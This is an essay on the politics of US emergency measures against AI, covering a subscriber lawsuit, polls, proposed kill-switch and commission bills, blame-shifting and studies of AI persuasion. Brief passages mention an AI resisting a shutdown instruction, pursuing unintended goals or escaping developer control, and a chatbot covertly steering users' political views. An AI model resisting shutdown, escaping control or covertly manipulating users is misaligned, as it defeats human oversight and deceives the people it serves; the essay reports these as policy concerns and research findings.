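On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is a September 12 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day.

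The subscribers want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services. A class action gets around the free-riding problem that Olson described. Suppose a slowdown makes a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 20 million people. Nobody would go to court over $24 a year, but together they would lose $480 million a year, which is enough to interest a law firm, and the other subscribers wouldn't have to do anything.

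The lawsuit is still weak evidence that users would resist an emergency measure. It has four plaintiffs, which is too few to show how many subscribers are angry. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. A government order would avoid their main complaint, though Legion's lawsuit shows that such an order could face other complaints.

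### Do voters want AI to slow down?

In a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and NORC, published in October 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. Both Democrats and Republicans expressed concern about the speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

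People who think AI is developing too fast might welcome a halt to training new models but not agree to give up the ones they use. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Politicians should be careful about treating such polls as support for a shutdown.

The AP-NORC poll's question about speed did not mention the possible downsides of slowing down. Most respondents also thought it highly important for the government to grow the economy, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Many of them must hold these views while also being concerned about speed, and the poll doesn't show which they would give up. A better question would be whether people would still want a slowdown if it meant losing their chatbot for a month, or if their retirement savings fell by 5 percent. Support would probably drop, but it is hard to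 say how far.

Some voters might see a halt as a gain. About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to protect the country's workforce. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. For someone in his position, slower progress could mean several more years of work. Their support could offset some of a legislator's losses, unless the measure caused a recession and they lost their jobs anyway.

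### Who could give the order?

The US government already has some emergency powers that might apply to AI, though Congress wrote them for other purposes. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* considers the Defense Production Act, export-control rules and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising, and section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 somewhat less promising.

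The June order relied on export-control law and may not survive in court. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the question unsettled.

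The Defense Production Act can push in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The company was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills that would create powers specifically for AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, would let the secretary of homeland security order a large AI company to cut off users or shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give emergency powers to the secretary of commerce (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Anthropic has circulated a third proposal in Congress. Politico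 published it in October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What has to happen first | A serious incident | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
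| What the order could stop | Use of a model | Development, release or a company's internal use | Release or use of a model |

The Kill Switch Act would apply after something had gone wrong. The incidents it lists include an AI system killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million in damage through unintended behavior, interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. A company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime or risk fines of up to $20 million a day.

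The bill takes some account of the effect on users by directing officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its work to an earlier version. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) still identifies a problem for businesses that need uninterrupted service. The company would also have to notify users, as far as practicable, of the order and its possible effects on them. The notice would help them prepare, but they would also learn from it that the government was responsible.

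Of the three proposals, the FRONTIER Act most clearly covers a training halt. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Short orders limit the damage if the government has overreacted. But the secretary would have to renew a longer halt every three months, and could be blamed each time for prolonging it.

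Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to block a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic says the government issued the June order in reaction to a way around Fable 5's safeguards that exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. If that is right, the order would probably have failed this test.

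Supporters of stricter rules attacked the draft. Shakeel Hashim wrote in the publication Transformer that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it makes blocking a model much harder. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides some state laws. The company had argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Going to court would make the process more open, and a judge who approved an order would share responsibility for it. But an emergency may not leave time for a hearing.

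In September the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both House bills will expire in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them before it ends. None of the three proposals would require members of Congress to vote on individual orders. All three target particular developers or models, so a general limit on chips would probably need a different law.

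### Blame for doing nothing

Voters can also punish politicians for failing to prevent a disaster. Some already seem dissatisfied with how little the government has done about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was going to let AI companies "do whatever they want". People may disapprove of Trump's AI policy because they disapprove of Trump, but few thought either party had an advantage on AI, so either could gain support by handling it better.

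A politician who prevents a disaster has trouble proving it, because voters see the cost of the measure but not the harm it prevented. Economists and political scientists usually use natural disasters as their example. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the two researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

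The June order had the same problem, and secrecy made it worse. The letter did not explain the danger in any detail, and Anthropic publicly argued that other companies' models could do the same things. Customers knew that two models were no longer available, but if the order prevented a serious cyberattack, hardly anyone outside the government could have known.

This gives politicians a reason to wait too long. Suppose withdrawing a model would lose the president 2 votes in every 100 but prevent a disaster that would lose 15. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, waiting would lose an average of 1.5 votes in every 100, so a president who cares only about votes would wait. Acting would lose fewer votes only if the chance exceeded about 13 percent (2 divided by 15). The country might reasonably want the president to act at a much lower risk.

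A written warning could give the president more reason to act. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If ignoring such a report doubled the president's loss after a disaster to 30 votes in every 100, the president would gain politically by acting once the chance of disaster exceeded about 7 percent. Officials might then become too cautious, withdrawing models over warnings that turn out to be false.

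The Kill Switch Act reduces the problem of invisible benefits, because people would usually have seen some evidence of danger before the government acted. For the same reason, the government might act too late to prevent the first disaster.

Members of Congress are less exposed than the president to blame for inaction, since there may be no vote showing who failed to act. They could protect themselves further by passing one of these bills. If a secretary had the power to stop a dangerous model and did not use it, voters would have an obvious person to blame. Without such a law, the president could say after a disaster that Congress had never provided the power to prevent it.

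## Would a commission take the blame for an AI emergency measure?

No commission has yet had binding power to halt or restrict an AI system, so any answer has to be inferred from base closures, pay raises, central banks and experiments. Americans proposed several new bodies for AI in 2026, but most would leave the final decision with Congress.

### Who would decide under the 2026 proposals?

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, October 2026) called for a bipartisan commission that would issue its first report within six months. Its members would include leaders of congressional committees, former officials, outside experts and people from the AI companies. The commission would ask what emergency action the government can take, but it could not order any. One of Baird's precedents is the 9/11 Commission, whose findings became law only after Congress acted on them.

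Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a joint select committee of Congress instead, to deal with the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better ones. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland also wants a bipartisan joint committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has suggested a select committee in a letter published by his office (2026). A committee of legislators is the reverse of delegation, because it puts particular members of Congress in charge of the subject.

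The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* would create a commission to study how AI changes jobs, training and taxes. The commission would have 13 months to recommend laws and would close 120 days later. Congress would not have to vote on its recommendations. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* lists Google and IBM among the bill's supporters, but companies risk little by supporting a commission that cannot order them to do anything.

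The exception is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), which suggests a regulator, probably with five members, that could write rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". Courts could probably review the orders.

| Proposal | Serving legislators among the voting members | Could it order an emergency measure? |
|---|---|---|
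| Baird's commission | Some | No |
| Joint select committee | All | No |
| Economy of the Future Commission | 4 of 10 | No |
| Sunstein's regulator | None | Yes |

### The ruling on firing commissioners

Even Sunstein's regulator would probably not be independent of the president. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter was told only that her service did not fit the administration's priorities.

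On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the firing was lawful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses it must answer to the president, who can remove them at will. Under this reasoning, an agency uses executive power when it applies a law to private parties, for example by issuing binding rules or suing them. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners from being removed at will.

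On the same day, however, the Court sided with a member of the Federal Reserve's board whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads this as upholding the board's protection because of its "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. A new AI regulator would not have the Federal Reserve's history.

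An order to switch off a company's model uses government power against a private party. The base-closure commissions never had to use such power, because the bases belonged to the government and the president approved every list of closures. Congress could copy that arrangement for AI, but then the president would have to sign every order.

Sunstein thinks Congress probably could not make the regulator independent, and suggests that the president could publicly promise not to fire its members without good cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but it would still have some political force, because a president who broke it to stop an order would draw attention to the firing.

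The ruling probably weakens a commission's protection of the president more than its protection of Congress. Before the ruling, if an independent commission withdrew a popular model, the president could say that the law prevented any interference. Now an opponent can reply that the president could have fired the commissioners. Feinstein found that people do not see an agency as more accountable when the president can remove its leaders, so few voters may think of this reply themselves, but an opponent can explain it in one sentence. Members of Congress cannot fire commissioners, so they can still blame both the commission and the president.

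Congress can still make it harder for a president to control a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes somebody from the minority party. Such rules could stop a president from pushing an order through, but the president could still block one by firing the members who support it. The rules could also slow the commission down, a serious drawback in an emergency.

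### Tracing a model withdrawal and a training halt

Arnold's three conditions for tracing a loss to a legislator give quite different results for the two measures. The table covers the case where a commission gives the order.

| Condition | Withdrawal of a popular model | Halt to training new models |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptible effect | Yes, for its users, the same day | Not at first, except for AI companies and their investors |
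| Identifiable government action | Yes, because the company would announce it | Yes, but most people would have no loss to explain |
| Visible contribution by the legislator | Only the vote that created the commission, unless Congress votes on the order | The same |

If Congress voted openly to order a model withdrawn, the withdrawal would meet all three conditions. Having a commission order it instead would weaken only the link to the legislator. A training halt would hardly meet the first condition for most voters, so a commission would have little blame to remove, except in the few districts where AI companies employ many people.

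But the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary decide on individual orders, and Anthropic's draft would use a court. Congress is not considering open votes on these orders, so members would avoid such votes even without a commission. Compared with a secretary, a commission would mainly protect the president's party, since voters can easily connect a secretary with the president who appointed him or her.

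Congress might still prefer a commission because it distrusts the administration. The Democrats won both chambers in November and will face a Republican president in January. In 1990 a Democratic Congress rejected Secretary Cheney's list of bases and created a commission instead. A Democratic Congress might similarly worry that a Republican secretary would spare favored companies. After the Slaughter ruling, though, a commission would offer less protection against favoritism than it did in 1990.

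### Where the blame could return to Congress

Members of Congress have to vote to create a commission, and an opponent can use that vote against them. This did little harm with base closures, because Congress voted before anyone knew which bases would close. A vote on AI would attract more attention. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

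How much blame legislators avoid by delegating may depend on how likely the law makes the unpopular decision. Bartling and Fischbacher measured responsibility by how much each choice raised the chance of the bad result. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the government will withdraw an AI model this year, creating a commission raises it to 3 percent, and the commission's order raises it to 100. By this measure, the legislators are responsible for 2 of the 99 points, or about 2 percent. If the law instead required the withdrawal of any model that failed a certain test, and this model had a 50 percent chance of failing, their share would be 49 of the 99 points. Players in the experiment blamed delegators more than the measure implied, so legislators would probably receive more than 2 percent of the blame in the first case. The comparison still suggests that a commission with wide discretion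 would protect them better than one with detailed instructions.

A disapproval rule, which lets Congress reject a commission's measure, could put the blame back on members by giving them a second vote. If the measure hurts every district, few members will be unaffected and free to vote to keep it. The pressure to reject it would be greater in an emergency. Congress had up to 45 days to consider a base-closure list before any base closed, but an order against a dangerous model would have to take effect at once. Members would be voting while their constituents were already without the service, and they could restore it by rejecting the order.

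In a real emergency, however, members would also have to consider what might happen if they restored access to a dangerous model. A vote to save a base carried no such risk. The risk of restoring access could make protest votes less attractive, but only if the public believed the danger was real.

A new commission would also lack the reputation that helps an established body attract blame. The European Central Bank was already well known when newspapers began to blame it more than governments for euro-crisis policies. An AI commission might have to make its first major decision within days, before most people had heard of it. The people best able to judge a model may also come from companies that the public distrusts. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust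 the leaders of AI companies. Sunstein raises the possibility that the companies could be made to pay for the regulator, which would give critics another reason to doubt it.

The base-closure commissions were new too, so a commission doesn't need a long history to take the blame. But they had months of public hearings to become known before any base closed. An AI commission could gain some public recognition before an emergency. Sunstein would have it report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation, possibly in both secret and public versions. Its members could also be well-known people, since experiments on federal programs suggest that identifying a responsible official helps to shift blame.

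Instead of relying on a fast-acting commission, Congress could write an automatic trigger into law, such as one requiring a model to go offline if a test showed that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. But this might protect members less, since delegating to a die deflected only about half as much punishment as delegating to a person in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. In the earlier invented example of a data-center shutdown, a member lost 5.4 votes in every 100 after an open vote. If blame fell as it did in the game, the member would lose about 1.7 with a human commission and 3.5 with an automatic trigger.

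People might accept a sensible safety test more readily than the die, which chose at random. But Congress would have chosen the test, and members could be blamed for setting the limit too low. As a compromise, the trigger could suspend a model for a few days while a commission decided whether to extend the suspension. This would keep the speed of an automatic rule and still give the public a human decision-maker for any longer suspension.

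### What if opponents campaign with persuasive AI?

A commission protects legislators partly because several steps separate their vote from its effects. A user who is angry that a model is gone has to connect its removal to the order, the order to the commission, and the commission to a vote that may be years old. An opponent can make this easier by naming the legislators who cast that vote, and AI systems could be very good at explaining the connection.

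Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy statement, then had an AI or a human try to change their minds in a text conversation. The human persuaders included elite debaters who were paid to prepare and offered cash prizes for success. They moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with people who chatted about something else, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, it was more than three times as good as canvassers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

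The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones.

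This could be a particular problem for a legislator who has delegated a decision. A leaflet has room for "She voted to close our base", but not to explain how an old vote led to a commission's order. A chatbot can explain each step and answer objections. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. None of these studies tested attacks on a legislator for delegating, so we can only infer that such attacks would work as well as arguments about policy.

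An opponent also has to get voters into the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three states to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, it argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

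This covert campaign moved people by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, which could have been chance, although a broader measure of their views showed a small effect. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved another group by 21 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to bring up economic topics. More frequent arguments did not seem to make the campaign more persuasive.

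Some users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. A company that lost one of its models could instruct another to turn users against the legislators responsible, but it would risk losing customers for little political gain. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a campaign by checking the chatbot's answers.

A model withdrawal might give chatbots better opportunities to discuss who was responsible than basic income did. Only about 0.7 percent of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the midterm elections, but if a popular model were suddenly withdrawn, many people would probably ask another chatbot why. It could then discuss the commission and Congress without changing the subject. An accurate answer might hurt a legislator who had hoped that voters wouldn't trace the decision back to Congress.

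The effect of even a very persuasive conversation with an AI fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among the people they could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Opponents would therefore do best to attack just before an election. Congress kept most base-closure rounds out of election years, but it cannot choose when an AI emergency happens. Legislators can at least use AI to defend themselves too, and they will have a better case if they can explain the danger.

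### Why a commission might still protect legislators

Broad burdens have one political advantage over concentrated ones, because no legislator has a special claim to an exemption. Representatives fought hard for their own military bases and traded votes to save each other's. They could not easily do this with an AI model that people use everywhere, because an exemption for one district would be almost impossible to enforce. A commission would face less pressure to spare particular places, and legislators who let its order stand would not be singling out a colleague's district for harm.

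If the loss is mild, there may also be nobody to lead the opposition. Most users of a withdrawn model can switch to another and have little reason to campaign. One small company sued over the June order against Anthropic's models, but the models were new, so the case is weak evidence of how people would react to losing something they had used for years.

People may also be willing to trust experts about a technical danger that they cannot judge themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent wanted the United States to establish safety guardrails for AI. Many people distrust AI executives, so they have reason to want a second opinion when a company says its model is safe. Commissioners who had seen the secret evidence could give that opinion without publishing the evidence. When Anthropic disputed the danger behind the June order, the public had no independent body to tell it who was right.

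The experiments give only modest support to this argument. Miller and Reeves found that involving a presidential commission did not make people expect policies to work better. But their experiments did not cover secret or highly technical dangers, where an expert's opinion should matter most. It is reasonable to think a respected commission would help, though nobody has shown it.

Delegation could also protect legislators from being blamed for doing nothing, which is already a serious risk for them. In September, House Democrats urged the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Hickenlooper told the candidates for Senate leader that Democrats had a "two-year audition" to deliver on AI safety and two other priorities. Legislators who create a commission can say they acted. If the commission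 ignores a warning and a disaster follows, they can blame the commissioners.

A commission could therefore reduce a politician's losses whatever it decides. In an earlier invented example, withdrawing a model would lose the president 2 votes in every 100, and a disaster would lose 15. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, waiting would lose an average of 1.5. Suppose a commission halved the loss from a withdrawal to 1 vote and cut the loss from a disaster to 5. The president would then lose 1 vote if the commission withdrew the model and an average of 0.5 if it waited, both less than the 1.5 lost by waiting without a commission. The commissioners have no votes to lose, so they would be freer to act when the chance of disaster was too low to persuade a politician.

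The argument that a commission would take the blame is weaker if the president can fire the commissioners. Commissioners who want to keep their jobs may avoid an order that the president dislikes, and the president may then get the blame for their caution as well. The argument still holds fairly well for members of Congress, who have no such power.

The comparison with base closures is most encouraging for a training halt. A halt would hurt few districts at first, and their representatives could protest and be outvoted, as Tejeda and Fazio were in 1995. If one order covered every company training frontier models, it would also work somewhat like an all-or-nothing package, because no company could complain that it had stopped while its rivals continued.

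Some AI companies may even welcome a halt. Baird notes that the leaders of the major AI developers have called for a slowdown and regulation. No company wants to stop alone and lose customers to rivals, so an order halting all of them could solve a collective dilemma, as the base-closure commissions did for Congress. The order would not cover foreign competitors, however, and the companies would probably cooperate less the longer the halt lasted.

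Mayer argued that the base-closure commissions worked because members of Congress already agreed that some bases had to close, but Baird describes Congress and the president as far from consensus on what government should do about AI. A majority may agree that a dangerous model should be stopped but disagree about how dangerous it has to be. Unless Congress settles this in the law, the commissioners will have to make a broad political judgment as well as a technical one, and members of Congress who dislike it will want to take back the decision.

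### Changes that could reduce the blame

Five changes, addressing different parts of the problem, could help a commission protect politicians from blame. Nobody has tested any of them on an AI measure, so the effects described here are inferences.

Compensation would reduce the loss instead of moving the blame for it. Refunding a $20 monthly subscription to 20 million people would cost $400 million a month. If the refunds halved the chance that an affected voter would turn against a member, they would halve the member's expected loss, as would a commission that took half the blame. A business that depended on the model would be harder to compensate, because its losses could be much larger than its subscription. Payments to the AI companies would be politically risky, because few people trust those companies' leaders. Any payment from the government would also remind people that the government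 had caused the loss.

Early endorsement by both parties would reduce the blame voters place on the party in power, and a commission barely affects that blame. In the earlier example of a broad measure, a commission cut a member's expected loss from 8.1 votes in every 100 to 5.4, and most of the remaining loss came from blame on the party. If an agreement between the parties reduced the party's share of the blame from 0.5 to 0.2, the member's loss would fall by the same amount again, to 2.7.

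The parties would have to agree before an emergency, because afterward the opposition would have a strong reason to attack. Requiring support from commissioners of both parties would help the agreement last. But the parties already compete over AI safety. Hickenlooper's letter presents a new committee partly as "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That framing is unlikely to persuade Republicans to share the blame for an unpopular order.

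Short expiry dates would make an order easier for people to tolerate, and letting the commission renew it would keep legislators off the record. If Congress had to vote for each extension instead, members would lose much of the protection they had gained. The measure would also end if Congress did nothing, whereas under a disapproval rule it would continue.

Limits on reopening the decision would protect members of Congress in a similar way. The base-closure law guaranteed them a vote if they wanted one, because an attempt to reject the closures was almost certain to fail. If a majority might reject an AI measure, Congress would do better to omit that guarantee or delay the vote until the first order expired. Opponents could still introduce an ordinary bill, but they would have to get it through committee and secure floor time.

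Congress cannot prevent a later majority from changing the law, and determined members can sometimes force a vote indirectly, as they did over the 1989 pay raise. The president's veto is a stronger barrier to repeal. In the Slaughter case, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take back powers it has given to agencies, since a president is likely to defend those powers. That would help an emergency measure survive, but it also makes the charge of abdication more serious, because Congress might be unable to take power back from a commission that used it badly.

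Finally, politicians could openly accept responsibility for creating the commission. They would lose some of the protection that delegation is meant to provide, but in Miller and Reeves's experiments, executives who accepted blame after a crisis kept more support. The approach especially suits a president, because a president who can fire commissioners will find it hard to deny having control over them. The president could say that the commissioners made the decision on the evidence and that he or she chose to let it stand.

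Members of Congress would gain less from such a statement, because voters expect less leadership from any one of them. They could still defend their vote for the commission by explaining the danger it was meant to prevent. This would be safer than denying any connection with the order, since an opponent or an opponent's chatbot could easily find the vote.
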